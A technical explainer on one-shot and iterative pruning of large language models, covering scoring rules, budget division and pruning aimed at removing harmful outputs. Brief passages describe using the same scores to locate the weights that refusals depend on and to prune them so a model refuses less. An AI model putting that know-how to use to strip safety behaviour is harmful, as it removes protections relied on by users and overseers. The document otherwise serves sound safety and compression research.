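# Iterative and One-Shot Pruning of Language Models: What Each Preserves and What Each Removes

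## What pruning is, and what "one-shot" and "iterative" mean

Pruning removes weights from a trained neural network, either by setting some of them to zero or by deleting whole blocks of them. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The usual goal is a smaller model that is cheaper to run and behaves as much like the original as possible. Newer work aims to remove a particular behavior, such as writing harmful instructions, and leave the rest unchanged. Either goal can be pursued with one-shot pruning, which makes the whole cut at once, or iterative pruning, which makes it in many small steps and re-examines the network after each.

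### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state, and passes the hidden states through a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Attention mixes information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query and key projections set how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, the value projection sets what passes between them, and the output projection writes the result back into the hidden state. Attention runs as several parallel heads, each with its own slice of these matrices. The MLP handles each token separately, expanding the hidden state into a longer list of values, called neurons or channels, and then shrinking it back to its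 original size. A component is one of these matrices or blocks, such as an attention output projection or an MLP layer.

Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that pruning researchers often use, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, and a hidden size of 4,096. The MLPs hold roughly 70% of its eight billion weights. The rest are in the attention matrices, the embedding table that turns tokens into hidden states, and the output head that turns hidden states into next-token probabilities. Pruning usually leaves the embedding table and output head unchanged.

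A mask records which weights are removed. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) describes pruning as turning a model $f(x; W)$ into $f(x; M \odot W')$, where the mask $M$ holds a 0 for every removed weight and a 1 for every kept weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For example, the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) turns the weights (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, 0.02) into (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0). The formula uses $W'$ instead of $W$ because some methods also change the weights they keep. With very large models, software often writes the zeros straight into the weight matrices instead of storing a separate mask (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*).

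Sparsity is the share of weights removed, and a sparsity figure means little unless one knows which weights it counts. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B to "50%" sparsity by zeroing individual weights, which left 4.5 billion of its 8.0 billion weights. This removed half of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices, but only about 44% of those in the whole model.

Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in a matrix without changing the matrix's shape. Structured pruning deletes whole units (neurons, heads, layers) and leaves a smaller dense model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), for example, each MLP neuron has three strips of 1,536 weights, so deleting one neuron removes 4,608 weights. Semi-structured pruning falls between the two. Its common 2:4 pattern zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, which some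 NVIDIA chips can use to run faster.

Xu and colleagues compared these options at equal size. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, halved it in several ways, and retrained each result on 50 billion more. As a control, they trained each target architecture from scratch on all 250 billion tokens.

| What the cut removes | Layers | Hidden size | MLP neurons per layer | Accuracy, pruned and retrained | Accuracy, trained from scratch |
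|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 16 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Hidden channels and MLP neurons | 32 | 3,072 | 9,216 | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Two weights in every four | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| Single weights anywhere | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Accuracy is the average over eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Finer-grained pruning preserved more of it, but the gaps are small, and at 2:4 the order of the last two columns reverses under a different scoring method. On the TPU chips in that study, models with half their weights removed by unstructured pruning ran no faster than the full model.

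### From Optimal Brain Damage to lottery tickets

Pruning began as an iterative procedure. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla trained a network to read handwritten zip-code digits, estimated how much deleting each weight would raise its error, deleted some of the weights with the lowest estimates, retrained the network, and repeated the process. They could delete about 60% of its 2,578 free parameters with almost no change in performance. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Pool and colleagues applied the same cycle to much larger networks, but used a simpler rule that removed every weight below a size threshold. On AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, a single aggressive cut plus retraining shrank the network fivefold without loss of accuracy, and repeated cuts shrank it ninefold. In *The Lottery Ticket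 Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin changed the step after each cut. They reset the surviving weights to their values before any training, and trained again from there.

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting values, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket. To find one, they trained the network, removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and repeated the process. On a small digit classifier, the tickets kept the full network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained. With the same mask but new random starting values, accuracy dropped once about 21% of the weights remained, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern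 of connections. A single large cut also found winning tickets, but repeated pruning found better ones at small sizes.

If each round of iterative pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, getting below 4% of the original weights takes about fifteen rounds, each with its own training run. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems. The term "ticket" is also used in work that follows a different procedure. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) use "unsafe tickets" for subnetworks they consider responsible for harmful outputs. They prune a finished model and never reset or retrain it, so the name is an analogy and their results do not test the lottery ticket hypothesis.

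### Pruning without retraining

Few laboratories can afford to retrain a model with 175 billion weights after every round of pruning. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) showed that a model this large can be pruned without any retraining. They zeroed half the weights in the attention and MLP matrices of OPT-175B, an open model, in about four hours on one GPU.

Methods of this kind still need some text to run through the model, called calibration data, because how much a weight matters depends on the inputs that reach it. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 262,000 tokens in total, drawn at random from a general web crawl called C4. The choice of text can matter a good deal, and text from the test tasks doesn't always work better than general text. In *From Local to Global*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) removed 40% of Llama-2-13B with an existing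 method, LLM-Pruner. The pruned model averaged 55% accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks after calibration on C4, but 42% after calibration on samples from the tasks themselves.

The usual yardstick for the result is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a held-out text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

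Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens. On a standard Wikipedia test set, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.35 before pruning and 8.21 after SparseGPT removed half its weights. Removing the half with the smallest absolute values instead raised it above 40,000. Pruning hurts smaller models more. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, a scoring method that needs little computation. It reports that removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, and to 17.29 when weights were chosen by absolute value. Because perplexity is an average over ordinary text, it may change very little when a model loses a rarely used ability.

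### Three meanings of "one-shot"

In the SparseGPT paper, Frantar and Alistarh use "one-shot" to mean that no retraining follows pruning. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) use it to mean that the method ranks the weights only once. They do retrain after pruning, so their one-shot method would not meet the SparseGPT definition. In a third usage, "one-shot" means only that all the pruned weights are removed in a single step. Frankle and Carbin use the word in roughly that way for a network that they train once, prune once, reset, and then train again in full.

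A method can have some of these properties without the others, as SparseGPT does. It works through each weight matrix from left to right, 128 columns at a time. For the first block, it scores the weights and picks the ones to remove. It then zeroes them column by column, adjusting the weights further to the right after each removal to make up for the error. It scores the second block only after these adjustments have changed that block's values. A matrix with 4,096 columns goes through 32 such rounds. SparseGPT is therefore one-shot in that nobody retrains the model, but it neither computes all its scores at the start nor removes everything in one step. It is not quite iterative either, since it never goes back over a finished block.

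*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) describes the opposite mixture. Its method removes a few neurons, recomputes every score on the smaller network, and repeats until it reaches the target, with fine-tuning (further training) only once at the end. Most readers would call this iterative, but it is one-shot under the definition in *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025), which covers any pruning that finishes before fine-tuning begins.

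| Method | Scoring | Removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and Carbin, one-shot version | Once | One step | Full training from the reset values |
| Janusz and colleagues, one-shot version | Once | One step | After the cut |
| SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh) | Afresh for each block of 128 columns | Block by block | None |
| Wang and colleagues, iterative version | Afresh at every step | Up to 256 steps | None |
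| *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* | Afresh at every step | Several steps | Once, at the end |
| Han and colleagues, iterative version | Afresh every round | Several steps | After every cut |

Both definitions are simplest if they leave out retraining. One-shot pruning scores the weights once and removes the full amount in a single step, whether or not retraining follows. Iterative pruning removes a small amount, re-scores the remaining weights, and repeats until it reaches the target.

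### Four choices, and what a fair comparison changes

After choosing what kind of unit to remove, the designer of a pruning method has four more choices to make, which Blalock and colleagues group slightly differently. The first is an importance score, which estimates how much the output or the loss would change without a given weight or component. The second is whether to remove the same share from every component (uniform pruning) or more from some than from others. The third is the number of pruning steps, and the fourth is whether and when to retrain.

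How pruning is divided among layers can matter as much as the number of steps. In *Scalpel and Brush*, no standard method that removed an equal share of MLP neurons from each layer stayed within the permitted loss of output quality, even at 5% removal. Three runs in which an AI agent chose the neurons, with uneven shares across layers, stayed within that limit at 12.5% to 22%. The agent's masks also differed from the baselines in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of uneven shares.

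The steps also need a schedule. To remove 80% of the weights in eight steps, a constant schedule removes 10% of the original weights each time. A geometric schedule removes about 18% of the remaining weights each time, so the first step removes about 18% of the original weights and the last only about 4.5%. Any benefit from pruning in steps has to come from re-scoring the weights between steps, retraining the model, or both. If the ranking stays fixed and no retraining happens, removing the lowest-ranked tenth of the weights and then the next-lowest tenth gives exactly the same mask as removing the lowest fifth at once.

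A fair comparison of one-shot with iterative pruning therefore changes only the number of steps, with re-scoring between them, and keeps the scoring rule, the division of the budget, the total sparsity and the retraining fixed. Few comparisons do this. The ninefold and fivefold figures for AlexNet come from networks that also received different amounts of retraining. Si and colleagues' one-pass baseline prunes uniformly across the model, while their stepwise versions target particular components, so both the number of steps and the division of the budget change. Wang and colleagues came much closer by running one method with 1, 32, 64, 128 and 256 steps and no retraining. Janusz and colleagues fixed the scoring rule and the target sparsity. Because every extra step in their protocol brings extra retraining, they also ran a comparison with equal computing budgets.

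Comparison across papers is even harder. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers and found 195 different combinations of dataset and architecture. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method.

### Compression and the removal of a behaviour

When the purpose of pruning is compression, any loss of ability is undesirable. Ideally, the pruned model behaves just like the original but is smaller or costs less to run. People pursuing this goal usually need only one set of calibration data, which should be as general as possible.

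Pruning to remove a behaviour aims to make the model worse at one thing without damaging anything else, which requires two sets of text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score the weights once on harmful answers and once on ordinary tasks, then remove those that matter for the harmful answers but not much for the ordinary tasks. Si and colleagues likewise look for cuts that make unsafe text harder for the model to predict while safe text stays easy. Unlike in compression, sparsity is not a goal in itself. Orgad and colleagues zero about 0.001% of the weights or less, too few to make the model usefully smaller. Speed doesn't matter here either, so the poor hardware support for unstructured pruning is not a problem.

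Judging the result also takes two measurements. The first is the unsafe rate, the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier labels unsafe. A model so badly damaged that it produces only gibberish would get a perfect score, so the unsafe rate is only meaningful alongside the second measurement, utility, which is how well the same pruned model still does ordinary tasks.

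## How weights are scored and the budget divided

The most direct way to score a weight's importance is to set the weight to zero, run the calibration data again, and compare the results. For a model with eight billion weights, this would take eight billion runs, so practical methods use a formula instead. The common formulas differ in how much computation they need and in the kind of change they estimate.

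In the formulas below, $W_{ij}$ is the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a component's matrix. It multiplies input feature $j$, one of the numbers that enter the matrix for each token, and the product is added to output $i$.

### Magnitude

The simplest score is the weight's absolute value:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

Magnitude pruning needs no calibration data and almost no computation. It works well when the input features have similar sizes, because a small weight then contributes little to the output. Suppose instead that an output is $0.1\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is usually around 100 and $x_2$ around 1. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, even though it contributes about 10 to the output and the larger one contributes about 0.5.

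Large language models have features like $x_1$. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* notes that in models with more than about six billion weights, a few features are about 100 times larger than typical ones, and that zeroing them badly damages the model's predictions. These large features are probably a large part of why magnitude pruning ruined OPT-175B at a sparsity that SparseGPT handled easily.

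### Scores based on the loss

A second family of scores estimates the change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which for a language model is usually the negative log-probability of the calibration text. Near the weight's current value, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss by a straight line plus a curved correction. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero then changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -W_{ij}\,g_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}W_{ij}^2$$

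where $g_{ij}$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss as this weight varies) and $H_{ij}$ is the curvature in the same direction.

The first-order score keeps only the slope term, weight times gradient, and usually takes its absolute value:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}\,g_{ij}|$$

Pruning researchers often use "SNIP score" to mean the absolute value of a weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. One forward and one backward pass over the calibration data give the gradients for all the weights. The main drawback is memory use. At two bytes per number, a model with eight billion weights takes 16 GB, and the gradients take another 16 GB.

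A score based on the slope can be inaccurate when the loss is strongly curved. For example, if a weight has value 1 and the loss is $(w-1)^2$, the weight is at the minimum, so its gradient and first-order score are both zero, but removing it raises the loss from 0 to 1. The curvature is 2, so the second-order term gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 1^2 = 1$, which matches the increase exactly.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla built Optimal Brain Damage around this second case. They assumed that training had brought the network to a minimum, dropped the slope term, and scored each weight by

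$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}W_{ij}^2$$

They also ignored how removing one weight changes the effect of removing another. Accounting for these interactions requires the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of weights. It has 6.6 million entries for their network of 2,578 parameters, and would have about $6\times10^{19}$ for a model with eight billion weights. They kept only the diagonal, which has one curvature value per weight.

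The assumption of zero slope is less natural for a language model. Training may bring the average gradient over the whole training set close to zero, but the gradient on a few hundred chosen passages can be far from it. Wang and colleagues write out both terms but use only the first, citing earlier results in which scores based on first-order information performed competitively with more elaborate ones.

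### Wanda

Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", avoids gradients altogether. Its score multiplies the weight's magnitude by the size of the input feature that the weight reads:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2, \qquad \lVert X_j\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t x_{tj}^2}$$

Here $x_{tj}$ is the value of feature $j$ at token $t$, and the sum runs over all tokens in the calibration data. Each input feature has one norm, so a matrix with 4,096 columns has 4,096 norms. The code printed in the original paper computes the same thing.

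The Wanda score measures how much removing a weight changes the output of its matrix. Removing $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ at token $t$ by $W_{ij}x_{tj}$. Squaring these changes, adding them over the tokens and taking the square root gives the score. It is exact for a single removal, but later layers may amplify the change or be unaffected by it.

Wanda ranks the weights in a matrix in the same order as Optimal Brain Damage would if the loss were the squared error in that matrix's output. With this loss, the slope is zero because the unpruned matrix has no error, and the curvature is $2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$. The Optimal Brain Damage formula then gives $W_{ij}^2\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$, which is the square of Wanda's score. SparseGPT starts from the same squared error but also accounts for correlations between input features, which requires inverting a matrix. For a hidden size of $d$, the work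 grows with $d^3$ for SparseGPT and $d^2$ for Wanda. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* reports that computing Wanda's scores can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's.

| Score | Formula | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert$ | The weights alone | Size of the weight |
| First-order | $\lvert W_{ij}\,g_{ij}\rvert$ | Text, forward and backward passes | Change in the model's loss |
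| Optimal Brain Damage | $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ij}W_{ij}^2$ | Text, gradients and curvatures | Change in the model's loss at a minimum |
| SparseGPT | $W_{ij}^2 / [(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{jj}$ | Text, forward pass, matrix inversion | Change in one matrix's output after the other weights adjust |
| Wanda | $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ | Text, forward pass | Change in one matrix's output |

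In the SparseGPT formula, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable.

Wanda's score takes less compute than SparseGPT's and is nearly as accurate. With half the weights removed from LLaMA-7B, average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. On LLaMA-2-70B, Wanda and SparseGPT both stayed within 0.2 points of the unpruned model's 67.1%, while magnitude pruning lost about six points. Some later methods use gradients again. *Wanda++* (2025) adds a gradient term to Wanda's score, arguing that the first-order gradient carries information the score lacks.

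Wanda prunes the model one layer at a time, from first to last, and measures each layer's input features after pruning the earlier layers. It scores each weight only once, but the scores in later layers reflect the earlier pruning.

### Aiming a score at one behaviour

All of these scores except magnitude depend on the calibration data. Scores computed only on harmful answers would pick out many weights that also matter for grammar, word meanings and other parts of a fluent answer, so removing a behaviour requires two sets of text. Methods differ in how they combine the scores from the two sets.

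One way is to divide. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding ability from several models while keeping their ability to predict ordinary text. They scored whole neurons by

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{\text{Importance of } n \text{ on text to forget}}{\text{Importance of } n \text{ on text to retain} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For importance they tried four statistics of the neuron's activation: how often it is above zero, its mean absolute value, its root-mean-square value and its standard deviation. The choice hardly mattered for MLP neurons in one family of models (OPT) and mattered a good deal in another (Galactica). The mean absolute value was the most reliable overall.

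Si and colleagues score each weight by dividing its Wanda score on unsafe responses by its Wanda score on safe ones. They use only the response tokens, not the prompt, reasoning that unsafe behaviour arises while the model is generating. They calibrate on 32 representative responses of each kind, each at most 50 tokens long. The method needs no gradients, which keeps memory use low enough to prune a seven-billion-weight model with 18 GB.

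One weakness of a ratio is that it ignores absolute size. A neuron with importance 0.02 on unsafe text and 0.01 on safe text gets the same score as one with 200 and 100. Removing the first neuron will probably achieve nothing, while removing the second may seriously damage ordinary answers.

Wanda scores are also never negative, with or without the ratio, so they measure how much a weight affects the output but not in which direction. Some features that are very active during an unsafe response may be pushing the model towards a refusal, and cutting the weights applied to these features could make the model less safe.

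The signed first-order score deals with this by keeping the sign that the usual version discards. Orgad and colleagues compute

$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

on harmful responses and average it over the calibration set. The predicted change in the loss from removing the weight is $-I_{ij}$. A negative score therefore means that removal would raise the loss on harmful text, making that text less likely, so the weight supports the behaviour. A positive score means that the weight suppresses the behaviour, and they leave such weights alone. When they want a model that refuses less, they do the opposite and prune the weights with the most positive scores.

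Averaging signed scores gives zero for a weight that scores $+0.3$ on half the examples and $-0.3$ on the other half, even though the weight matters for every example. That is acceptable when choosing weights to remove, since such a weight does not consistently support the behaviour, but it would be a poor way to choose weights to protect. Orgad and colleagues therefore use unsigned scores for ordinary tasks, which count a strong influence in either direction. They report that using signed scores for removal and unsigned scores for protection gave the best trade-off.

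They also found that scores computed on plain text worked substantially better than scores computed with the special markers that normally surround the user's and assistant's turns in a chat model's input. This is perhaps because the markers raise the scores of weights that process the format. For the ordinary tasks, 412 examples worked better than 128, but larger samples brought no meaningful gain.

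### The set difference, worked on six weights

Orgad and colleagues combine the two scores without dividing them. They take the top fraction $q$ of weights for the harmful behaviour, take the top fraction $p$ for benign tasks, and prune the weights that are in the first group and outside the second:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{benign}}(p)$$

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same construction in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* to locate the weights that refusals depend on. They took the top-scoring shares of weights within each row of a matrix.

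Six invented weights show how it works. The harmful score is signed and the benign score is unsigned.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful text | Harmful score | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.36 |
| B | −0.3 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.1 | −2.00 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.50 | +0.35 | 0.07 |
| E | −0.9 | 0.05 | −0.045 | 0.27 |
| F | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0.0005 |

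Let $q = 1/2$ and $p = 1/3$. The three weights that most support the harmful text are A, B and C, and the two most important for benign tasks are A and E. A is in both groups, so only B and C are pruned. To first order, removing them raises the loss on harmful text by $0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50$ and changes the loss on benign text by at most $0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05$.

With unsigned scores on both sides, the top three weights for harmful text would be A, D and B, and the method would prune D and B. But D suppresses the harmful text. Pruning both weights would change the loss on that text by a predicted $-0.35 + 0.30 = -0.05$, so the harmful text would become slightly more likely.

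Ranking by ratio leads to a different mistake on the same numbers. F has the highest ratio, $0.01/0.0005 = 20$, against 10 for both B and C, so it would be cut first, even though removing it does almost nothing. The set difference does not include F, because F is not important enough to the harmful text to be in the first group.

The set difference is crude in its own way because it uses a sharp cutoff. It fully protects a weight just inside the top fraction for benign tasks but does not protect one just outside. The settings also do not fix the sparsity directly. In the example, $q$ is 50%, but the method removes only a third of the weights, and it would remove fewer if the groups overlapped more.

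Orgad and colleagues choose $p$ and $q$ by trying different values on held-out data. Among settings that bring a harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) below 0.1, they pick the one with the highest accuracy on trivia questions. If no setting brings the score below 0.1, they pick the least harmful one that loses no more than a tenth of the trivia accuracy.

### What a ratio of two Wanda scores actually ranks

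The ratio used by Si and colleagues has a consequence that their paper does not discuss, derived here from their published method.

Write $u_j$ for the norm of feature $j$ on unsafe responses and $s_j$ for its norm on safe ones. The ratio for a single weight is

$$R_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\,u_j}{|W_{ij}|\,s_j + \epsilon} = \frac{u_j}{s_j}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\epsilon/(|W_{ij}|\,s_j)}$$

The weight's magnitude appears above and below the line. When $\epsilon$ is very small compared with $|W_{ij}|\,s_j$, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and the magnitude nearly cancels:

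$$R_{ij} \approx \frac{u_j}{s_j}$$

The right-hand side contains no $i$, so all the weights in a column, which read the same input feature, get almost the same score. For example, with $u_j = 6$, $s_j = 3$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.02 scores 1.99997 and a weight of 0.002 scores 1.9997. Only weights extremely close to zero score noticeably lower than the rest of their column.

The method effectively ranks features, so cutting the top 10% of weights in a matrix removes nearly complete columns, with perhaps one partial column at the cutoff. Comparing weights within each row, as the original Wanda does, would not change this, because every row would rank the features in nearly the same order. The later step that rescales scores within each component does not change it either, since it preserves their order.

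In Mistral-7B, the main model in their study, the attention output projection has 4,096 columns, one for each of the 128 values that each of the 32 heads produces. A 10% cut would remove about 410 columns. The second MLP matrix has 14,336 columns, one per neuron, so a 10% cut would disable about 1,434 neurons. Although this is nominally unstructured pruning, its effect should be very close to deleting whole neurons and head channels, as Pochinkov and Schoots do explicitly.

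The norm of a feature over $T$ tokens is $\sqrt{T}$ times its root-mean-square value. So $u_j/s_j$ equals, up to a constant factor that depends on the number of tokens, the Pochinkov and Schoots ratio with root-mean-square importance, applied to the inputs of a matrix.

Taking the ratio of a weight's two Wanda scores cancels the weight's magnitude and leaves a factor that is the same for the whole column, so the ratio can't rank weights within a column. A ratio of first-order scores would still rank them, because the gradients that remain after the magnitude cancels differ from weight to weight.

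Si and colleagues print a definition of Wanda that differs from the original. Their formula takes the norm of each token's whole list of features and adds these norms over the tokens, which gives a single number for the entire matrix. Taken literally, this would give every weight in the matrix nearly the same ratio, and the tiny effect of $\epsilon$ would cause the largest weights to be removed first. The experiments probably didn't work this way, given how much ability the pruned models kept. More likely, the code uses the original definition and the formula in the paper is a mistake.

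The paper does not link to any code that could settle this, but anyone with a pruned model from the study could quickly check the derivation by counting the zeros in each column. If the derivation is right, a few columns in each pruned matrix will be almost entirely zero and the rest will have almost no zeros.

### Dividing the budget

To turn a ranking into a mask that removes, for example, 40% of the weights, the method must also decide how much of that 40% should come from each component.

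The simplest rule removes the same share of every matrix, such as 40%, which guarantees that no part of the model loses nearly all its weights. The original Wanda is stricter and removes the same share from every row, so that each output loses the same number of inputs. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* reports that comparing weights within rows was consistently better than comparing them across a whole layer, for both magnitude and Wanda scores, even though some outputs presumably matter more than others. The same change brought no such benefit in image classifiers.

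Layer-wise rules use a heuristic to set each layer's share of the budget. Wang and colleagues describe two such rules. OWL bases the shares on statistics about outliers, the unusually large activations that are important in language models, and FLAP bases them on how much activations vary. Within each layer, that layer's own scores still determine what is pruned.

Their comparison on Llama-2-13B gives some idea of the benefit. All four methods removed whole structures, such as attention heads and MLP neurons, and used general web text for calibration. The figures are average accuracy across question-answering tasks.

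| Method | Shares | 20% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, structured version | Uniform | 66.4% | 58.2% |
| LLM-Pruner | Uniform | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| OWL | Set per layer | 66.6% | 59.9% |
| FLAP | Set per layer | 66.2% | 61.7% |

At 20%, the division of the budget hardly seems to matter. At 40%, both layer-wise methods do better than the others, but they also differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to how the budget is divided.

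Global ranking puts all the scores in one list and removes the lowest-scoring components wherever they are in the model. The scores themselves therefore determine how unevenly the budget is divided, with no separate heuristic. Wang and colleagues rank attention heads and MLP neurons this way, scoring each by the sum of its weights' first-order scores. The loss is a natural basis for the ranking because it measures every removal by its effect on the whole model. In a single pass on Llama-2-7B, global ranking gave lower perplexity than uniform Wanda at 20% removal but much higher perplexity at 50%, so Wang and colleagues turned to many small steps.

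Producing four pruned models took about seven minutes with Wanda or LLM-Pruner and 14 with OWL, while one run of the global method took 126 minutes. That run produced 112 usable models of different sizes along the way, or about one a minute, so the extra time per model depends on how many someone wants.

There is less reason to prune evenly across components when the aim is to remove a behaviour. Si and colleagues give each component a single score, then remove 10% of the weights from one component at a time. Components that are never picked keep all their weights. The greedy version always picks the highest-ranked component, while the beam search starts from the top five and keeps the pruned versions that do best on validation text.

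### Why scores need normalising

Global ranking and choosing between components both require scores that are comparable across the model, and raw scores often aren't. Wanda measures a change in the output of one matrix, and a change of 1 in the output of a query projection has no fixed relation to a change of 1 in what an MLP adds to the hidden state. Magnitudes are even less comparable, because doubling every input to a matrix and halving its weights would halve the magnitude scores without changing the output.

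Loss-based scores have a common unit, so in principle they need no adjustment, but Wang and colleagues found that attention scores were often ten times as large as MLP scores. This may be partly because the scores are summed over weights, and an attention head in Llama-2-7B contains about 2.1 million weights, about 170 times as many as the 12,288 in an MLP neuron.

Suppose three heads score 10, 20 and 30, and three neurons score 1, 2 and 3. Removing the lowest three removes every neuron and no heads. Dividing each score by its group's average turns both sets into 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the weakest head and the weakest neuron are equally likely to be removed. Wang and colleagues similarly normalise attention and MLP scores separately, and accuracy improved. This approach assumes that the two groups are equally important on average, so if attention matters more, the normalised scores no longer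 reflect that.

Si and colleagues convert each score to a z-score by subtracting the component's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. They then rank components by the sum of their top-scoring weights' z-scores. A component therefore ranks highly if a few of its features stand out from the rest, whatever its overall level. For example, if one component has ratios 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and another has 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the highest z-score in both is 2, even though the second is far more active on unsafe text throughout.

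Adding the z-scores instead of averaging them also favours large components. In Mistral-7B, the second MLP matrix has 3.5 times as many weights as the attention output projection and 14 times as many as the value projection. If their scores had the same spread, their totals would differ by the same ratios. Size can't have been the only factor, though, because two thirds of the components the method pruned in this model were attention output projections.

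## Why removals interact, and how greedy and beam search respond

The scores described so far apply to removing one weight on its own. Pruning removes many weights, and the combined effect of removing them can be far larger or far smaller than the sum of the separate effects. One-shot pruning ignores this, while greedy and beam search partly account for it by re-scoring the network after each removal.

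### The terms that single-weight scores leave out

Suppose a method sets every weight in a set $S$ to zero. The Taylor expansion from the previous section then becomes

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(S) \approx -\sum_{i\in S} w_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in S} H_{ii}w_i^2 + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j\in S}} H_{ij}w_iw_j$$

Each weight now has one index instead of two. $H_{ij}$ is an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, which measures how much the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$ changes when weight $j$ moves. The first two sums add up single-weight scores, and the third has one cross term for every pair of removed weights. Removing both weights in a pair raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects if the cross term is positive, and by less if it is negative.

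Removing ten weights involves 45 cross terms, and removing a thousand involves 499,500. Most are probably tiny, and positive and negative ones partly offset each other. Still, their number helps explain why single-weight scores can work when few weights are removed but fail when many are.

Optimal Brain Damage sets every cross term to zero. Its successor from the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses these terms to adjust the surviving weights after each removal, but chooses weights one at a time. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) also use the cross terms to choose which weights to remove, looking for the set whose joint removal increases the loss least. They suspect that loss-based scores have not reliably beaten plain magnitude pruning because these scores evaluate each removal in isolation.

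The expansion also has limits. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024), which applies the same idea to much bigger networks, notes that researchers usually drop the higher-order terms, assuming that the weights they remove are small. That assumption should hold better for several small cuts, with a fresh expansion after each, than for one big cut.

### Two weights that do the same job

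Let $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ read the same input, and let $w_3 = 1.1$ read a different one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_3-1.1)^2$$

which is zero before pruning. Removing $w_1$ alone raises it to $\tfrac12(1-2)^2 = 0.5$, and removing $w_2$ alone does the same. Removing $w_3$ alone raises it to $\tfrac12 \times 1.1^2 = 0.605$.

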